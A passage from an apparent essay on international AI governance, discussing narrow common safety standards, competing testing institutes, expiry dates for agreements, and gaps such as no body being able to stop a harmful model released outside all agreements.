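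This favors a narrow set of common minimum standards for the worst cross-border risks, with several institutes competing to find the best ways to test for them. There must be a way to correct mistakes in the common standards, and Cihon and colleagues suggest regular renegotiation and expiry dates. They also warn that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, because it might block better efforts without solving the problem. The 737 MAX case suggests a further protection, letting any member act more strictly on its own in an emergency.

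In late 2026, capture of a global AI body is still a distant risk, but gaps in international governance already exist. Cihon and colleagues propose watching whether international bodies contradict each other, work together, and fill gaps on their own initiative. The Paris Call and the institutes' network show some cooperation, and the commitments so far are too loose to conflict much. But if a developer in a country outside all these agreements released a model that attacked banks in Barbados, no international body could order the developer to stop. Barbados could restrict the model at home and ask the developer's government for help.
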